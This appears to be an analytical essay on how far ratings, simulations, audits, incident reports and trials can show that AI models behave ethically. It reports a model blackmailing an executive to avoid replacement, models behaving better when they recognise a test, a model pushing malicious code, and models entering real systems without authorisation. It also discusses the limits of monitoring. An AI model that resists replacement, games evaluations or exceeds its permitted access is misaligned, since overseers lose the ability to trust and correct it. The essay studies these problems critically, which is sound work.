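In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu looked for a mismatch between how hard models said a choice was and how they made it. In April 2025 they ran GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 15 times each on scenarios from a study of human decisions. In one scenario, the model plays a chief executive who can afford either safer working conditions or less pollution. After choosing, the model answered five questions about how difficult the decision had been.

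| What the choice was between | Example | Average difficulty reported by the models |
|---|---|---|
| A moral value and an ordinary one | Worker safety or higher production | 2.30 |
| Two ordinary values | Better pay or a shorter commute | 4.93 |
| Two moral values | Worker safety or less pollution | 4.69 |

When choosing between a moral value and an ordinary one, the models chose the moral value every time. People find choices between two moral values the hardest, but the models rated them about as difficult as choices between two ordinary values. The models also chose between moral values more decisively than people do, despite rating those choices as difficult. Hubbard and colleagues think this discrepancy makes the models less trustworthy.

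That may be too harsh. People split about evenly between the two moral values, but as with the Moral Machine averages, that doesn't mean each person was undecided. Running a model 15 times is more like asking one person the same question 15 times than asking 15 people, so its answers should agree more. The models also differed from each other, with GPT-4o's difficulty ratings following the human pattern in 13 of 15 runs and Claude's in one.

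These choices were still answers to a questionnaire and did not affect safety at any factory. Giving the model a task to carry out is a better test of its conduct.

### Simulations in which wrongdoing pays

Many models now work as agents, which means they can use software to carry out tasks as well as write replies. Researchers can put an agent in a simulated workplace and give it a goal that bad behaviour would help it reach.

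In 2025, Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several developers. In one scenario, the model controlled an email account at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, although nobody had told it to.

One such run refutes the claim that a model never blackmails anyone. If no run had included blackmail, that would have shown only that the model doesn't readily resort to it in situations like this one. The 96% figure doesn't estimate how often the model would do this at work, because the researchers deliberately left it few other ways to avoid replacement. They knew of no similar case in real use.

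Simulations are still useful because they let researchers study rare situations before anyone gets hurt. Researchers can also change one detail at a time, such as whether an executive plans to replace the model, to see whether the model's behaviour changes. But a simulation is much less informative if the model detects that it is in one.

### When a model recognises the test

Hartshorne and May's tests worked because the children thought nobody could tell whether they had cheated. A model may detect that it is being tested because a scenario is suspiciously neat or resembles tests described in its training text. If it then behaves better than it otherwise would, the result doesn't show how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test. Orne's participants also worked out what experimenters wanted, though they were usually trying to help.

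Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real before it acted. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test. The researchers didn't randomly assign runs to these two groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways too. Still, the gap is large enough to justify caution about a model that behaves well in tests.

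Passing a test can be much weaker evidence of good behavior if a badly behaved model can recognize that it is being tested. Suppose it can't, and passes 50% of the time, while a well-behaved model passes 99% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.99 / 0.50, or about 2, so ten independent passes multiply the odds that the model is well behaved by more than 900.

Now suppose the badly behaved model recognises the test 80% of the time, and always behaves when it does. It passes

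0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 90%

of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.1, and ten passes multiply the odds by only about 2.6. If the model recognised every test, passing would tell us almost nothing, however many tests there were. Failures remain informative, because the badly behaved model still fails ten times as often as the well-behaved one (10% against 1%).

A model that recognises a test can sometimes look worse than it is, because it may treat the scenario as fiction and play along, as a person might in a game. Researchers therefore can't assume that the true rate of misbehaviour is higher than the one they measured.

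During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 pressed a real software developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the newer models did so because of better training or because they realised they were being tested. Another test of the same kind wouldn't settle this, because both explanations predict good results.

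Training can create a similar problem even if a model never thinks about being in a test. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to show whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the model to do well on them.

### Audits by outsiders

A developer that tests its own model has a stake in the result, so it helps to have someone else check. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, along with other materials Anthropic provided. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", though it thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis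 and experiments.

METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how well Anthropic's alignment assessment of the model would detect problems. It thought the model's recognition that it was being tested might have weakened the results. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more. An outside reviewer can thus discover that a developer's tests miss more problems than the developer believes, which good scores on those tests would not reveal.

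Audits can also cover several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that examined the risks from AI agents the companies use internally. Looking at several developers together makes it easier to see whether a problem is limited to one of them.

The main weakness of an audit is that the auditor depends on the company for access and information. Even an independent auditor can also get wrong results if the available methods are poor, and Cotra argues that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an increasingly powerful AI would try to undermine human control.

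### Records of real use

Real users give a model genuine tasks, so it has less reason to suspect a test. METR said it was more confident about Opus 4.6 because the public had already used the model for weeks without major incidents. This seems sensible, because somebody would probably have noticed if a model often did something disastrous and obvious.

An AI can go weeks without a major incident and still cause less visible harm. If a chatbot persuaded thousands of people to cut off a relative after hearing only one side of the story, there would be no single event for a newspaper to report. Researchers can look for such cases in transcripts, as Sharma and colleagues did with 1.5 million Claude conversations, but transcripts don't show what happens after the conversation ends. For example, a transcript may include a landlord's letter to a tenant but not show that the tenant later moved out.

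People also don't ask a new model to do everything it can do. If a model has had no opportunity to misuse a company's bank account, its clean record isn't evidence that it would use one properly. When a developer gives the model new tools or more freedom, its old record covers less of what it now does.

### Incident reports

Incidents show what a model has done, so they are hard to dismiss as artefacts of a questionnaire. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

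Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. That search missed some transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and staff found the fourth incident in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or greater severity.

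The search is very large, but we can't infer from its size how often it misses an incident. Finding all four known cases is only modest evidence that it misses few. If the search had a 47% chance of detecting each incident, it would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴), so a search that misses half of all incidents could, with some luck, have produced this result. The four cases were also alike, and the search might be worse at finding other kinds of misconduct. Anthropic could test this by planting transcripts of other kinds and counting how many the search finds.

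It is also unclear what the incidents show about Claude's values. A person who breaks into a building during what they think is a drill has made a mistake, though we might blame them for ignoring signs that it wasn't a drill. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled this better. The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached real systems, but not whether it should have realised that they were real and stopped.

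In a June progress report, METR (2026) charted incidents on two scales: how far the AI knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and how deceptive it was. The chart distinguishes an agent that openly does too much from one that hides what it did, even if the damage is the same. The first scale is difficult to apply, though, because someone has to judge from a transcript what the model understood.

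Incident reports can show that a kind of misconduct happens, but researchers can't calculate its rate from them without knowing how many opportunities there were and how many cases went unreported. A company that searches hard for incidents will also report more than one that doesn't look, so ranking companies by the number they disclose would penalize the more honest ones.

### Trials that measure effects on people

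Researchers can test whether an AI is good for its users by randomly assigning people to different versions and measuring what happens to them. In 2025 Fang and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or one of two voices and to different kinds of conversation. They collected more than 300,000 messages. People who used the chatbot more tended to end the study lonelier and more dependent on it.

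However, the participants chose how much to use ChatGPT. Heavy use may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have used it more. Random assignment can separate such explanations only for the things researchers assign. Everyone in the study used ChatGPT, so the study couldn't show what would have happened to them without a chatbot.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for trials like this and warns about several problems common with AI. Participants in the comparison group may use a chatbot anyway. If the assigned chatbot lowers the share of people who apologise after a quarrel by 10 percentage points, and 30% of the comparison group secretly use it too, the measured difference shrinks to about 7 percentage points. A company may also update the model halfway through, making it unclear which version caused the effect.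 The guidelines treat a single trial's result as evidence about one particular setup and set a stricter threshold than usual for new causal claims (*p* < 0.005 instead of 0.05).

A well-run trial can rule out a large average effect on its participants, such as a big fall in their willingness to apologise. Rare harm is much harder to detect. Severe risks to users' beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 Claude conversations, so a trial with 1,000 conversations would probably include one at most. Trials also usually measure only their participants, so they would miss harm to someone else, such as a brother who never got an apology.

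### How METR weighed the evidence in October 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines several of these kinds of evidence. It argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that their known misbehaviour would probably do little harm, and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It bases the last claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It also argues that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if it were wrong. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

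The report rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, notes that Anthropic had previously rated it "very low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

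These judgements are compatible. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe requires a model to be badly disposed, to be capable of causing one and to get past the safeguards. If the probabilities are 10%, 0.1% and 50%, each given the ones before it, the overall risk is

0.10 × 0.001 × 0.50 = 0.00005,

or one in 20,000. Most of the reassurance comes from the middle number. If a later model has a 20% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 1%, although the model's character is no worse. A bank may likewise be safe from a dishonest cashier who has no key to the vault, until it promotes him.

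A low risk of catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that a model is ethical. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied partly on the models' limited capabilities when it agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. That reason becomes less reliable with each new generation of models.

Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. If a dangerous model would have produced a similar report to a safe one, the report's favourable findings have a likelihood ratio near 1. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside readers, who hadn't seen those examples, had reason to be more confident than the reviewers were.

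Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could find gaps in the report's reasoning, but they couldn't check the underlying records for anything it had missed. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. It did neither, and METR didn't change any of its conclusions, but if Anthropic had blocked the review, readers would have had no way to learn about it.

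### Letting evaluators inside

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the team has six members and that Anthropic gave them company equipment and a place to work. Boero adds in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require some redactions.

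Anthropic also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with more organisations. It says evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong, and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Barring share ownership removes an obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator that wants to keep its access to a company may still hesitate to embarrass it.

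Employee-like access addresses the main weakness of the October review because evaluators can look for evidence that the company didn't think to include, but others may still not see that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI was speeding up the company's research, omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

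Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't check whether METR chose the right one. Cotra wants the evidence about risk to be public because people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgements they can't examine. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a test in full can help the next model recognise it.

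In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each examines an agreed set of questions and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Companies now release new models every few months, so after a long delay the findings could appear when most users have already moved on to a model that the assessors never examined.

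## What would a study that could support the claim look like?

High scores can support a claim about an AI's ethics only if a worse AI would have scored lower. The Delphi study couldn't check this, because the robot and the web page both gave answers from the same system. Researchers could check it with a known-groups test, in which they apply the measure to cases they already know to differ in some attribute and see whether the scores differ, much as someone might try a new thermometer in ice and in boiling water.

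The redesigned study below is an illustration that nobody has run. Its numbers are invented unless they come from a named study or a standard formula.

### Three versions of one robot

Two strangers, Ana and Ben, earn a joint bonus of £60 for transcribing recordings. They agree at the start to split it equally, but Ben does only a third of the work. Each then talks privately to a robot about how much to ask for. If their requests total £60 or less, each gets what they asked for. If the requests total more, each gets £15.

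The robot runs one of three versions of the same language model, and both partners get the same version:

- The plain version gives sound advice in unremarkable prose. It might tell Ben that the agreement still counts for something, but that he should admit how little he did.
- The flattering version finds reasons why whoever is talking deserves more.
- The polished version gives eloquent but unsound advice. It might help Ben write a gracious message that hides how little he did.

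The robot's body, voice and speed stay the same. Ibrahim and colleagues also gave their agreeable, neutral and challenging chatbots identical instructions on tone and formatting. Here the plain and polished versions deliberately differ in tone, to test whether people notice bad advice when it is well written. Adding a polished version that gives sound advice would show how much polish alone affects ratings.

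The flaw in the polished version mustn't be too obvious. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) had 663 people talk to an AI adviser, which then recommended the selfish option in an everyday dilemma. It gave plausible reasons, no reasons or absurd ones, such as that a laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated if its owner sold it too cheaply. People trusted the adviser least when its reasons were absurd, so nonsense can lower scores. But plausible reasons changed people's decisions no more than a bare recommendation did, which suggests that few people were weighing the reasons closely.

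In another of their experiments, people trusted the adviser more when it recommended the generous option. If sound advice always meant asking for less, people might give high scores only because they like generosity. The researchers should therefore vary who does more of the work, so that the sound advice for some people is to ask for more and for others is to ask for less.

### Who decides what is sound?

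A model told to give unsound advice may not do so, so before the experiment a panel of nine reads sample replies without knowing which version wrote them. The panel might consist of three ethicists, three professional mediators and three people who have been through disputes over pay. Working separately, they judge whether each reply gets the facts right, considers the absent partner, and makes a recommendation that a reasonable person could defend. They needn't agree on the ideal split. One might give Ben £20 and another £30, and both could still reject advice to hide the truth.

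The researchers publish how the panel split on every reply and use only the replies on which at least seven of the nine members agree. Nine people flipping coins would meet that rule 18% of the time, so the researchers also need a measure of agreement across all the replies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests a minimum of 0.70 on a standard measure where 1 means perfect agreement.

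The researchers check whether the result depends on whose judgement counts by repeating the analysis with only the ethicists' verdicts, then only the mediators', then only those of the people with experience of pay disputes. The experiment leaves out replies that divided the panel, so it can show whether users recognise advice that most careful judges would reject, but not whether they judge well when careful people disagree.

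### What participants know

The consent form says that people will try out an adviser that may sometimes be wrong. It doesn't mention morality or the three versions. The staff who run the sessions don't know which version the robot is using, and the analysts see only the labels A, B and C until they finish.

Researchers should also ask participants what they believed about the robot. In the lottery study by Maier and colleagues, only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human. Participants in the proposed study might likewise suspect that someone had built the robot to mislead them.

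Cheng and colleagues measured moral trust using only favourably worded items. The new questionnaire includes both favourable and unfavourable options, such as whether the advice was fair to both partners or one-sided. Balanced wording won't remove every bias. Maier and colleagues found that people who thought an adviser agreed with them more also thought it less manipulative (a correlation of about −0.4 for both human and AI advisers). A question about manipulation may therefore partly measure disagreement. The questionnaire should score likeability separately and include a factual question, such as whether the robot mentioned how much work the partner had done.

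The trial guidelines suggest planning for a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. At their strict threshold of *p* < 0.005, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 would require about 296 people per version, compared with 175 at the usual 0.05. Partners may also give similar answers because they share a dispute. If their answers correlate at 0.3, the study needs 30% more people, or about 1,150 in total. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 people in their three-week study, so recruiting that many is realistic online, though it would be harder for a study with a robot.

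### Two traits, three methods

The experiment with Ana and Ben can show whether scores separate one good adviser from two bad ones. To find out whether scores follow soundness more generally, researchers could compare 60 systems from different developers on the same 50 disputes. They would measure two traits by three methods:

| Method | Moral soundness | Likeability |
|---|---|---|
| User ratings | Whether the advice was fair or one-sided | Whether the adviser was pleasant or unpleasant |
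| Blind rubric scoring by experts | Correct facts, and attention to the other person | Warmth, courtesy and encouragement |
| Behaviour in tasks | How often the system reports true working hours when false ones would help its user | How often users choose the system for another task |

The experts should not have served on the panel, or they would partly be checking their own work. The next table gives the correlations we might expect across the 60 systems under two theories of what users' soundness ratings reflect.

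| Correlation between | If ratings track soundness | If ratings track likeability |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' soundness scores and soundness in tasks | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Users' soundness ratings and experts' soundness scores | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Users' soundness ratings and soundness in tasks | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Users' soundness ratings and users' likeability ratings | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Users' soundness ratings and experts' likeability scores | 0.20 | 0.60 |
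| Users' soundness ratings and repeat use | 0.15 | 0.50 |

We should first check whether the experts' ratings correlate with the AI's behaviour in tasks. If that correlation were near zero, at least one of the two would be a poor measure of soundness, and we couldn't use them together to judge the users' ratings. Here the correlation is 0.55 under both theories.

Next, we compare users with experts. A correlation of 0.60 between their soundness ratings is encouraging, but it could arise if pleasant systems also tended to be sound. So we check whether users' soundness ratings correlate more strongly with experts' soundness scores than with experts' likeability scores. They do if the ratings track soundness (0.60 against 0.20), but the order reverses if the ratings track likeability (0.15 against 0.60). This comparison is especially useful because the users and experts are different people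 using different forms, as Campbell and Fiske wanted. The correlation of 0.85 between users' own soundness and likeability ratings also suggests that they are giving one general impression twice.

Real results would probably fall between these extremes. Suppose users' soundness ratings correlate 0.45 with the experts' soundness scores and 0.70 with their likeability scores, and those two sets of expert scores correlate 0.50 with each other. Among equally likeable systems, the correlation between users' ratings and soundness would be

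(0.45 − 0.70 × 0.50) / √((1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.50²)) ≈ 0.16.

Most of the apparent agreement disappears. This correction can go too far, though, because people may like an adviser partly for its good advice.

### Why more raters wouldn't be enough

Each system contributes one data point to these correlations, so their precision depends heavily on how many systems the study includes. With ten systems, an observed correlation of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.89. With 60, the interval is 0.41 to 0.74. A million people rating Ana and Ben's three robots would still provide only three data points. The systems must also be reasonably independent, since 60 slight variations on one model would provide much less information than 60 different models.

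Each system needs many cases because it may do well on one dispute and badly on the next. Suppose systems' true averages differ with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and each system's performance varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 1.5. With *k* cases, the share of the variation in average scores that reflects real differences between systems is

0.5² / (0.5² + 1.5²/*k*).

That is 10% with one case and 85% with 50 cases. Extra raters reduce the noise in judging each answer, but they can't show how the system would handle a different dispute.

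### Asking again, and asking the other person

A week later, Ana and Ben learn how much work each of them did, what each asked for and what they received. They rate the advice just before and just after learning this, so the researchers can separate the effect of the new information from the effect of waiting.

Delaying ratings until users know the outcome can change the result. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained one shopping chatbot on simulated ratings made right after a conversation and another on ratings made after a simulated outcome. They then had 200 people use one or the other to choose a product. At first, users rated the two chatbots about equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After users learned whether the product met their requirements, the rating for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings fell to 2.65, while the other's was almost unchanged at 3.71. The regret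 rate was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second.

An AI's effect on users may change over time even when they learn nothing new. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that a relationship-seeking AI put users in a slightly better mood than a relationship-avoiding one. This benefit faded over repeated sessions, and the relationship-seeking AI didn't improve users' psychosocial health.

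Delayed ratings understate regret if dissatisfied users leave the study. If 30 of 100 users regret the advice and 20 of those 30 drop out, apparent regret falls from 30% to 12.5%. Researchers therefore need to report the dropout rate for each version. Users can also judge whether a television has the right resolution more easily than whether a request for money was fair, and a user who deceived someone may be delighted to learn that it worked.

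Each partner also reads the advice the other received and rates whether it was fair to them. Neither partner is impartial, and we should expect their ratings to agree only loosely. Campbell and Fiske described a study in which officers and their subordinates rated the officers on 11 leadership qualities. Only one quality had ratings from the two groups that correlated more highly with each other than with the other group's ratings of different qualities.

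Giving both partners the same version also allows a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If the robot tells Ana to ask for £45 and Ben to ask for £35, their requests add up to £80 and both lose money. Someone who sees only one of the conversations might think the advice is excellent.

### Results that would count as failure

Before collecting data, the researchers register their main outcome and the results that would count against the ratings. The plain version should get higher soundness ratings than both the flattering version and the polished one. Suppose they decide that a lead under 0.3 points on a seven-point scale is too small to matter. If the 95% confidence interval for the lead over the polished version runs from −0.2 to 0.2, the ratings have failed the test. If it runs from −0.2 to 0.8, the result is inconclusive. If the experts find no difference in soundness between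 the versions, the experiment was faulty and can't be used to judge the ratings.

The ratings might well fail such a test, since Cheng and colleagues found that people placed more moral trust in an adviser that sided with them against the Reddit forum's verdict.

If the ratings pass the test, they can be evidence for or against a particular AI. Suppose 80% of the systems judged sound from expert reviews and task results get high ratings, compared with 30% of the unsound ones. If a new system has a 50% chance of being sound, a high rating would raise that chance to 73%, and a lower rating would reduce it to 22%.

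The conclusion should still be narrow. The trial guidelines include a template that names the people and task, the comparison, the size of the effect and the period. A suitable claim would be that paid online workers rated the plain version 0.5 points sounder than the polished one in disputes over a bonus, over one week. This result would not show that users can recognise an ethical AI.

### Costs and remaining gaps

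Paying 1,150 participants £10 an hour for two hours each would cost £23,000, and their bonuses could add £34,500. Comparing 60 systems on 50 disputes would produce 3,000 conversations. Having three experts each spend ten minutes on every conversation, at £50 an hour, would cost another £75,000. Ten five-minute user ratings per conversation would bring the total to about £160,000, before salaries and the robot. A single robot would need more than 14 working weeks to hold half-hour sessions with all the participants.

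The study also poses an ethical problem, because the researchers deliberately give some people bad advice. Using strangers and small sums limits the harm, and the researchers can repay any losses and explain what they did. Cheng and colleagues similarly told participants afterwards that the chatbot's opinion had been assigned in advance, so it wasn't a real judgement of their behaviour. But using strangers and small sums also makes the study less realistic, because losing £15 to a stranger is very different from losing a friend.

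Even a successful study would reveal little about rare, serious misconduct, which a few thousand conversations could easily miss. A robot that gives fair advice about £60 might behave differently if it controlled someone's pension. The study wouldn't cover later versions of the model or harm to people outside the dispute. The trial guidelines are also new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them makes studies better.

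### A checklist for claims that rest on ratings

1. Did people rate only one system, or did the researchers include one they had independent reason to think was worse?
2. Did the raters know which answers came from the AI, or what the researchers hoped to find?
3. Did the researchers measure likeability separately, and did the moral ratings differ from it?
4. Who besides the raters judged the advice, and how often did those judges disagree?
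5. How many systems and situations did the study cover, as well as how many people?
6. Did people rate the advice before or after they saw its consequences?
7. Did anyone ask the other people the advice affected?
8. Which result would have counted against the AI, and did the researchers say so in advance?
9. Does the claim remain impressive if you replace "is ethical" with "seemed ethical to these people"?
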